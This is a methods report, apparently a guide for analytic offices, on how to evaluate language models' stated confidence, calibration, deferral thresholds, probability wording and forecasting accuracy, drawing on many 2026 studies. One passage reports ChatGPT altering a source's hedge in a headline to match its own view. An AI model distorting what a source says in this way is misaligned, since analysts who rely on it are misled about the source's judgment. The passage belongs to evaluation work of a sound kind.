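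Length can also distort scores. HealthBench, a test of health advice, awards points for meeting listed criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of eight OpenAI models, 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. Adjusting for length lowers its score to 50.9, the lowest of the eight. An evaluator can check for this distortion by comparing the judge's sensitivity and specificity on short and long reports.

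### When to doubt the experts

When a judge disagrees with the reference label, the judge is sometimes right. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on QAGS-C and SummEval, two older sets of news summaries that people had labelled for hallucinations. Two of the researchers re-examined cases where the models and the original label didn't all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

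When both models disagreed with the original label, the researchers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7 to 96.2 per cent and GPT's from 86.0 to 90.2 per cent. The share of summaries containing a hallucination also rose, from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent, so the original annotators had apparently missed some.

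The study probably overstates the improvement. The two researchers could see the models' explanations, and when they couldn't agree, the models' verdicts counted in the deciding vote. They also didn't review cases where both models agreed with the label, so they couldn't find errors that the label and both models shared. Even so, both models were wrong in 14 of the 84 cases where they both contradicted the label, which is a reason not to replace experts with a pair of model judges that agree.

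Experts' labelling mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of claims are false, and experts catch them all but also mark 2 per cent of sound claims as false. Only about a third of the claims they mark as false are really false, so a perfect judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 34 per cent. An office should suspect its labels if the experts often disagree, worked without a document that the judge had, or can't point to the passage that makes a claim false.

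The evaluator can fix this with a second blind review. She gives new experts the disputed claims, mixed with a random sample of undisputed ones, and hides the old labels and the judge's verdicts. She uses the corrections in the undisputed sample to estimate those needed across all undisputed claims, then recalculates the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the experts still disagree after reading the same passages, the definition of an error may be too vague, and she should publish the error rate under each interpretation.

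## Measuring whether stated confidence is calibrated

Once experts have labelled a model's answers right or wrong, an evaluator can test the model's stated confidence in two ways, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. The first test is whether answers given at 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. The second is whether low confidence helps a reviewer find the errors.

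### Where a confidence figure comes from

| Method | How the evaluator gets the figure | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated confidence** | Asks the model for a number from 0 to 100, with its answer or in a second request | Any user |
| **Repeated answers** | Asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree | Any user who can pay for the extra runs |
| **Token probabilities** | Reads the probability the model gave to each token of its answer | Users of services that release these figures |
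| **Internal activity** | Trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict correctness from the numbers the model computes as it works | The developer, or anyone running a model with public weights |

Users of a finished service can always ask the model for a confidence number or repeat the question and compare the answers, but they can see token probabilities only if the provider releases them. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three commercial models, and token probabilities were available only for GPT-4o. Comparing repeated answers is harder when they are long. A program can match short answers, but somebody has to decide whether two differently worded paragraphs mean the same thing.

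### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| **70%** | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points too high |
| **50%** | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points too low |

Expected calibration error is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

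calibration error = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10

The calibration error depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. If she puts all 100 answers in one group, their average confidence is 74 per cent and 68 per cent are correct, so the error falls to 0.06 because the underconfident answers cancel out some of the overconfident ones. Most evaluators group answers into ten confidence ranges of equal width. They should also publish the table, because the error alone doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

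Chance also inflates the figure. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.06 on average in a test of this size, because the share correct in each group would rarely match the stated confidence exactly. Only the 90 per cent group is clearly miscalibrated. If each of its answers had a 90 per cent chance of being right, the model would get 30 or fewer of the 40 right about once in 200 tests.

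The Brier score avoids grouping. For each answer, the evaluator takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and squares it. An answer given at 90 per cent adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Averaged over the 100 answers:

Brier score = (30 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.09 + 14 × 0.49 + 20 × 0.25) ÷ 100 = 0.226

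A lower Brier score is better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70 per cent, its expected score is 0.21 when it states 70 per cent and 0.25 when it states 90 per cent.

The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps, here 0.012. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared differences between the share correct in each group and the overall share correct. The groups are 75, 65 and 60 per cent correct and the overall share is 68 per cent, so resolution is only 0.0036. Uncertainty is the overall share correct multiplied by the share wrong, 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176, and the confidence figures do not affect it. Calibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.0120 − 0.0036 + 0.2176 = 0.226.

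### Why a useless model can score better

A second model might give the same answers but state 68 per cent confidence in every one. Its calibration error would be 0 and its Brier score 0.218, both better than the first model's. But its confidence wouldn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. If she had time for 20, she would have to pick them at random and would find about six errors. With the first model, she could check the 20 answers given at 50 per cent confidence and find eight.

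The usual measure of this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. There are 68 × 32 = 2,176 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 868 of them and the two tie in 760, so:

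AUROC = (868 + 760 ÷ 2) ÷ 2,176 = 0.57

The model that always states 68 per cent scores 0.5, the same as random numbers would, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The first model is therefore only slightly better than random numbers, and with 100 answers the difference could be luck.

Poor calibration is also the easier fault to repair. The office could read the first model's 90 per cent as 75, its 70 as 65 and its 50 as 60. On these answers the calibration error would fall to 0 and the Brier score to 0.214, but AUROC would stay at 0.57 because the answers would still rank in the same order of confidence.

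A study of mathematical research found the opposite fault, overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving. On the 87 that proved suitable, its average stated chance was 62 per cent, but it resolved only nine, or 10 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50 per cent every time. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.71, though nine successes are too few to estimate that figure precisely. It resolved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or more and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician would do better to use these estimates to choose which problems to try first than to treat them as actual chances of success.

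The right measure depends on how the office will use the stated confidence. If readers will act on "80 per cent" as a probability, calibration matters most. If the office will use confidence only to decide which answers to check, it needs AUROC or, more simply, the number of errors reviewers would find in the answers they have time to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It also depends on accuracy, so an evaluator should compare it with the score the model would get by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Choosing a model by calibration error alone is a mistake, because a model that did this would have no calibration error, yet its confidence would not distinguish any answer from any other.

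### How well models state their confidence

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) describes ConfidenceBench, a test of stated confidence that put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One human volunteer took the same test, with internet access and a minute per question. The last column of this table is derived from the accuracy.

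| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview** | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| **Human volunteer** | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

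The two leading models tie on the Brier score because Gemini 3.1 Pro got more answers right, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave more informative confidence figures. An office that can't check any answers should prefer Gemini, and one that will check the doubtful answers might do better with Claude. The volunteer's confidence was more informative than either model's, though one person is weak evidence about people in general.

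ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compare each model with a guesser who is right 25 per cent of the time, says so, and scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody would prefer the guesser's answers. The guesser scores well because it is wrong three times in four and admits it. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, and questions about kiosks are a long way from analysis, so the test is more useful as a design than as a guide to buying.

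Models often use only a few high numbers to state their confidence. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5 per cent of the responses had a stated confidence below 50 per cent, and the wrong answers also clustered at high values. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell during training, but its AUROC didn't improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

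Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't learn from confidence levels it almost never states. They first taught it to use the whole confidence scale and then applied the same reward, which cut the calibration error on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions, the first step alone cut calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. A developer could have presented this as a clear success by publishing only the calibration error.

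### Changing the wording

A confidence figure should stay the same when the user rewords the instructions and change when the answer changes. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models. Stated confidence typically varied by only a point or two across ten versions of the instruction to answer. But it also hardly changed when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. On two of the question sets, the extra change averaged only 3 and 7 points, even though conflicting answers to the same factual question can't both be right.

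Ordinary measures can fail to show that a confidence score ignores the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated a method that bases its confidence only on how hard each question is, and it had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a method would help an office decide which questions to give to a person, but not which of two conflicting answers to the same question to believe.

Rewording the request for confidence has a larger effect. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept 99 trivia answers fixed and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash to rate them again using two new prompts, one a paraphrase and the other asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4 and 9 per cent of answers crossed an 80 per cent threshold. An office should therefore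 settle on the wording before it measures calibration, and measure again if anyone changes it.

The same study shows how wrong labels can make a model look overconfident. The answer key initially marked four of DeepSeek's correct answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong, some only because the wording differed. The researchers also collected 100 claims from biographies, each with its own confidence. An automated judge marked 20 of them as contradicted by Wikipedia, and a manual check overturned 15 of those verdicts. Average confidence was 92 per cent for supported claims and 83 per cent for the five that remained contradicted, which is a small difference to rely on when choosing which claims in a report to check.

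### Signals the stated number leaves out

Some models' internal activity predicts their accuracy better than the confidence they state. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar trained probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80 in the model they examined most closely. Another predicted the confidence the model would state. The similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

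Miao and Ungar then altered the models' internal activity so that their stated confidence followed the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this cut calibration error from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5 7B. Nobody can do this through a finished service, and larger models may work differently.

They also found that the internal signals for confidence and accuracy pointed in opposite directions when a model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. Asking for confidence separately might avoid this, but it can also worsen the Brier score. When Meyer and colleagues asked for it in a second request, after the model had answered, DeepSeek's score worsened from 0.042 to 0.132 and Sonnet's from 0.049 to 0.061, although Sonnet's AUROC rose slightly. An office should try both ways of asking on its own questions.

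*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several confidence signals on 1,000 trivia questions, using Google's small Gemma 3 4B. The model stated near-maximum confidence almost every time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. A measure based on token probabilities reached 0.70, and the best probe reached 0.84. The study lists 0.999 for a measure based on ten repeated answers, but that measure appears to count how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key. Without the key, an office can only count how many answers agree, and the model may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

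Meyer and colleagues measured agreement without the key and got much weaker results. Agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, while stated confidence reached 0.96 and 0.94. All three further answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Stated confidence may be a better signal in these newer models than in Gemma, at least on trivia.

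The evidence closest to intelligence work comes from an older study by Mezzi and colleagues. They gave models 350 reports on hacking groups, averaging about 3,000 words, and asked for details such as the group responsible and the software vulnerabilities it used. They calculated GPT-4o's confidence in each detail by multiplying its token probabilities. The calibration error was 0.16 for the group's name and 0.28 for the vulnerability codes. When GPT-4o had to say from memory whether a group was criminal, state-backed or a spying operation, the error was 0.45.

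Further training on similar reports worsened calibration for most details, raising the error for attack campaigns from 0.25 to 0.48. Mezzi and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident, though neither of their measures shows whether confidence was above or below accuracy. GPT-4o is obsolete, so these results are weak evidence about current models. An office that plans to train a model on its own files would still need to measure calibration again afterwards, because the training could worsen it.

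### Deciding which answers go to a person

The usual rule is a threshold. Answers with a confidence at or above it go out, and a person checks the rest. *GLiDE* (2026) calls this deferral and distinguishes it from abstention, which a model learns in training. An office applies the threshold after the model has answered, so it can change the rule without changing the model. Two figures describe the result:

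coverage = accepted answers ÷ all answers

error rate = wrong accepted answers ÷ accepted answers

For the 100 answers in the worked example, a confidence threshold of 90 per cent gives a coverage of 40 per cent and an error rate of 25 per cent among the accepted answers, compared with 32 per cent without a threshold. A person would have to check the other 60 answers, and the improvement is only modest because the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones poorly.

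A better signal makes the rule worthwhile. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports an error rate of 7.3 per cent on 1,218 test questions. The 975 most confident answers contained 25 errors (2.6 per cent), so a reviewer who checked the other 243 would see about 64 of the 89 errors. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors, which is still consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.7 per cent.

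The office sets the threshold by first deciding the highest error rate it will tolerate, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends. It then labels a sample and calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each possible threshold. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, choose the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound within the limit. If the limit is 10 per cent and the bound is calculated at 95 per cent confidence, the sample needs at least 29 accepted answers with no errors, or 46 with one.

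The guarantee can be weaker in practice. Salem and colleagues wanted no more than 5 per cent of trials to exceed a 10 per cent limit, but with one small model, Qwen3-4B, 11 per cent did. They attribute this to the size of the labelled sample, about 586 questions. Trying 100 thresholds and keeping the most lenient one that passes may also contribute, since some will pass by luck. An office can guard against this by testing its chosen threshold on a fresh sample.

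A single threshold also doesn't account for how serious an error would be. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) studies which answers to inspect when reviewers can't inspect them all. Checking the least confident answers first makes sense if all errors are equally serious. Otherwise, the office can multiply the chance of error by the weight it has given that kind of error. A claim about nuclear cargo with a confidence of 95 per cent and a weight of 100 scores 0.05 × 100 = 5. A port name with a confidence of 60 per cent and a weight of 1 scores 0.4, so the reviewer should read the cargo claim first. This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, whereas sorting by confidence only needs them to be in the right order.

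### When calibration does not carry over

Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence in every answer and is right on 95 per cent of easy questions and 70 per cent of hard ones. In a test where 80 per cent of the questions are easy, it gets 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. During a crisis, 80 per cent of the questions may be hard. The same model would then get 75 per cent right while still stating 90 per cent confidence.

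Thresholds fail in the same way. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions, a single threshold broke the 10 per cent limit in up to 47 per cent of trials. In their main test, where the mix stayed the same, separate thresholds for each level of difficulty eliminated the violations for Qwen3-4B but cut the share of questions it answered from 85 to 48 per cent. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a similar failure in models that judge which of two answers is better. A threshold set for 10 per cent errors on an easier test allowed up to 20 per cent on a harder one. Thresholds set on harder tests were too cautious on the easier one, with error rates between 3.5 and 6.7 per cent, so people would have checked more answers than necessary.

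Sometimes confidence also fails to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, tested Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions. On standard licensing exams it got 72 per cent right, with an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions with ten options it got 15 per cent right, with an AUROC of 0.51. Neither stated confidence nor agreement among repeated answers did usefully better on a sample of 200 specialist questions. The best of five corrections to the confidence figures raised AUROC by 0.001.

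They then tested five larger models from 2026 using stated confidence. Qwen3.7-Plus fell from 0.87 on the standard exams to 0.61 on the specialist questions, and GLM-5.1 fell from 0.84 to 0.54. Kimi-K2.6 was close to 0.5 on both, so its stated confidence wasn't useful on either. The standard-exam figures are rough, because models that get about 95 per cent of 200 questions right make only about ten errors. But the models made many errors on the specialist questions, and for most of them, stated confidence barely distinguished those errors from correct answers.

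Some methods stay better calibrated than others when the questions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a method that estimates confidence from agreement between answers. When the test questions were in different languages from the calibration questions, the method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. An office still can't know in advance whether a change of subject will be as mild as this change of language.

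She and her colleagues used confidence to decide when a model should search for documents. They recommend searching every time if nobody has measured calibration on that kind of question. The equivalent rule for an analytic office is to send every answer on a new subject to a person until the office has enough labelled answers to set a threshold.

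## Scoring probability words and forecasts

Analysts usually write "likely" rather than "70 per cent", so an evaluator scoring such a report must first decide what number each word stands for. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has published a scale that assigns numbers to these words in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) has published another in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

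| American terms | Probability | British term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Almost no chance, remote** | 1–5% | **Remote chance** | above 0 to 5% |
| **Very unlikely, highly improbable** | 5–20% | **Highly unlikely** | 10–20% |
| **Unlikely, improbable** | 20–45% | **Unlikely** | 25–35% |
| **Roughly even chance, roughly even odds** | 45–55% | **Realistic possibility** | 40% to below 50% |
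| **Likely, probable** | 55–80% | **Likely or probable** | 55–75% |
| **Very likely, highly probable** | 80–95% | **Highly likely** | 80–90% |
| **Almost certain, nearly certain** | 95–99% | **Almost certain** | 95% to below 100% |

A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Adjacent American ranges share an endpoint, so 20 per cent fits two terms. The British ranges are approximate and have gaps between them. Other organisations' scales differ more. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90 per cent at the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100 per cent at the UN's climate panel and 60–90 per cent in NATO doctrine. A model's training text probably includes reports written on all of these scales, so an office should put its own scale in the prompt.

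### Likelihood and analytic confidence

ICD 203 also lets analysts state a confidence level, which differs from the confidence that models state. A model that is "80 per cent confident" that a plant has closed is giving what the directive calls a likelihood. Analytic confidence concerns the basis for the judgment, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. An analyst can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence, but give a little-known general a 50 per cent chance of winning a power struggle with low confidence because she has one source. To keep likelihood and confidence level distinct, ICD 203 forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence.

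People confuse confidence levels with probability words. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI (2024) released under a freedom of information request, blames the 2007 version of ICD 203 for requiring confidence levels without defining them. Most agencies adopted high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave the most weight to the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow the resulting levels. In 2015, ODNI added a rule that analysts must state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, but agencies were still rewriting their guidance in December 2018, and the paper suggests that most products default to "moderate".

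The paper illustrates the problem with two invented forecasts. In the first, analysts say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, which is plausible. In the second, they say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, which the paper calls nonsensical. Weak evidence shouldn't lead anyone to a probability of 95 per cent. The probability and confidence scales are therefore distinct but not independent, and an evaluator can automatically search a model's reports for "almost certainly" paired with low confidence.

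"Confidence" has several meanings. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and the responsiveness of the estimate to new information. Suppose a report gives a 60 per cent chance that the invented Norvik plant will close for good. The only evidence may be an unsigned newsletter, competent analysts who read the file may give figures from 30 to 80 per cent, and the estimate may soon be close to 0 or 100 if the owners meet tomorrow. A commander would react differently to each of these, perhaps by asking for more sources in the first case and waiting a day in the last. Their paper *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* describes experiments in which each meaning had its own effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions, and even inexperienced forecasters could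 tell the three apart.

An office could therefore ask a model about each one separately. It could also borrow the British criteria for rating the information, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. To test the answers, the evaluator gives the model the same file twice, attributing the main report to a proven source in one version and an untested source in the other. The likelihood may change too, but a model that reports "moderate" confidence both times isn't rating the evidence.

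### How people and models read the words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant. They measured how far each person's range overlapped with the ICD 203 band. If someone reads "very unlikely" as 1–15 per cent and the band is 5–20 per cent, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53 per cent.

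Readers who saw only the words averaged 32 per cent. A link to the full table raised the average to only 39 per cent, partly because fewer than half the readers clicked on it. Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the average to 66 per cent. The share of best estimates that fell inside the band rose from 59 to 82 per cent. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* reports a similar result for NATO's scale in an experiment with 1,202 people.

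PHIA prefers words because numbers can make a judgment look more precise than it is. That worry is reasonable, but a range in brackets hardly looks precise, and without one readers supply their own numbers. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the average best estimate for "unlikely" was 29 per cent. American rules allow an analyst to use the word for a 43 per cent chance of attack, so her reader may settle on a figure 14 points too low.

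Models and people assign similar probabilities to most of these words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, ten times each, and compared the averages with older surveys of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent among models and 37 among people. People also disagree with each other about "possible", some reading it as close to zero and others as close to 50 per cent. Neither intelligence scale includes the word.

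The models' numbers were also higher for nearly all the other words. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to almost 96. If a model uses "unlikely" for the same probability it reports when asked, readers will tend to take the word to mean a lower one. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent, but their numbers were still higher than people's. It also led GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, to sometimes put "impossible" at 50 per cent and at least once at 90. The researchers used one wording of the instructions and gave the models no official scale, so an office that supplies ICD 203 in the prompt may get better results, but it would have to test this.

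### Four tests of a model's wording

Evaluators can test probability words in the same way as numerical confidence, except that the share of judgments that prove true has to fall within the phrase's band. This takes more cases than most offices expect. If 15 of 20 "very likely" judgments come true, the share is 75 per cent, below the band's lower limit of 80. But a model whose "very likely" judgments come true exactly 80 per cent of the time would still get 15 or fewer right in 37 per cent of such tests. With 200 judgments, the chance of 150 or fewer coming true is about 5 per cent. The evaluator should also check that the share rises from each band to the next, because a model that calls everything "likely" will pass if about 70 per cent of the events happen.

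She can calculate a Brier score by replacing each phrase with the midpoint of its band, so that "likely" becomes 67.5 per cent. The widest bands span 25 points, so the midpoint is at most 12.5 points from the probability the phrase stood for. This adds only a little to the expected score, at most 0.125², or about 0.016. At the ends of the scale, though, a small difference in the score can correspond to a large difference in risk. "Almost no chance" covers both 1 and 5 per cent, so a commander should expect one event per 100 such judgments in the first case and five in the second. For disastrous events, the office should ask for a number as well.

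A model should also be consistent, using the same phrase for the same evidence. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested this with data that leave little room for opinion. In one question, they gave GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next would be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were below 99, so "likely" fits. GPT-4 beat random choice on all four consistency measures but was far from consistent on most. One measure tested whether the phrase moved in the right direction as the data changed, but it also accepted an unchanged phrase. GPT-4 scored well on it largely by choosing the same phrase every time, and its score fell steeply on a stricter version that didn't accept this.

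GPT-4 is long obsolete, but an office can copy the design. It can run a file through a model several times, change the order of the documents, and ask for both the chance that the plant will reopen and the chance that it won't. If the first answer is "very likely", the second should be "very unlikely".

Petridis and colleagues tested newer models by giving each one a number, asking for a phrase to express it, and then asking in a separate request what number the phrase meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For four of the 19 models, all small, the average difference was more than 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. This matters if an office has a large model draft its reports and a cheap one process them, because an error of 15 points is enough to turn "likely" into "roughly even chance".

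A model should also preserve probability words when it summarises a text. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other, "probable" that early vaccination raises the risk of autism. The first headline said the scientists "conclude" their finding, while the second reported a "possible link". ChatGPT agreed with the first claim and disagreed with the second, and it appears to have adjusted the scientists' hedge to match.

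A summary should report what the source thinks, so the second headline is a poor one even though vaccines don't cause autism. An analyst who relies on it can't see that the model has mixed in a view that isn't the source's. In the main experiment, the researchers asked ten models and a group of people how sure a named speaker was of a statement. Seven models gave answers broadly similar to people's, but the truth of the statement affected the models' answers much more than the people's. An evaluator can test for this by having a model summarise 100 hedged judgments, half of which contradict the answers it gives from memory, and counting the phrases that move to a higher or lower band in each half.

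Translation can cause larger errors. Tang and colleagues gave models the same expressions in English and Chinese. Most of the answers were close, but the typical reading differed by 10 points for "highly likely", and for "we doubt" it differed by 40 points with GPT-4 and 65 with GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", which almost reverses the meaning. To check a translation, a bilingual analyst can assign each phrase in the original to a band, and a colleague who sees only the translation can do the same.

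### Forecasting tests

Forecasts can be scored only once the outcome is known. Organisers of forecasting tests therefore write questions with a closing date and a rule for settling them, and record each forecast while the outcome is still unknown. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) gives the number of vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 as a typical example. Some questions are much harder than others, so a forecaster's score means little unless it is compared with others' scores on the same questions.

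The scoring rule should be proper, meaning it rewards honest probabilities, as the Brier score does. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. The two differ most on surprises. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 5 per cent and another 1 per cent, their Brier scores are close, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are further apart, at −3.0 and −4.6. An office that worries about confident dismissals of real threats should prefer the logarithmic score.

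Questions about past events are quicker to score, but the answers can leak from the training text or from a search that returns old pages updated after the event. Asking only about events that haven't happened yet prevents both problems.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs its tournaments this way. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round. This is a statistical tie, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time if the teams were equally good. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus multiplies logarithmic scores by 100 to get its points, so a 20-point gap means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability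 than the bots did. A 0.26-point gap means they typically gave it about a quarter of one per cent more.

An office that buys a single bot may not do as well. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The office also has to choose its bot before it knows which bots will finish in the top ten.

ForecastBench, another ongoing test, has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison depends on extrapolation, and the institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

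Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, which creates a different kind of leak: the forecasters can see the market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse on these questions than the price they were shown. None demonstrably beat it, and neither did the superforecasters. Good Judgment (2026), in *Not So Fast*, objects that top systems may be repackaging market prices, and that the questions are unlike those that decision-makers bring. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound for an analytic office, which may need to know something no market covers, such as what a particular ship is carrying. An office that wants to know what a model can do without help should remove prices and published forecasts from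 its material.

### Judgments that never resolve

These tests are good evidence that the best AI systems can now match expert forecasters on questions with a clear answer and a date. But much of analysis deals with questions that may never be settled, such as why a general moved a brigade or whether a government believes its own threats. Even the cargo of the Chinese ship is still publicly unknown. The judgments that can be scored aren't a random sample of analysts' judgments, because organisers choose questions they can settle.

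Forecasts can also be well calibrated on average but biased on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI progress may be one of these. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. That one miss proves little by itself, but underestimating progress every year indicates a bias.

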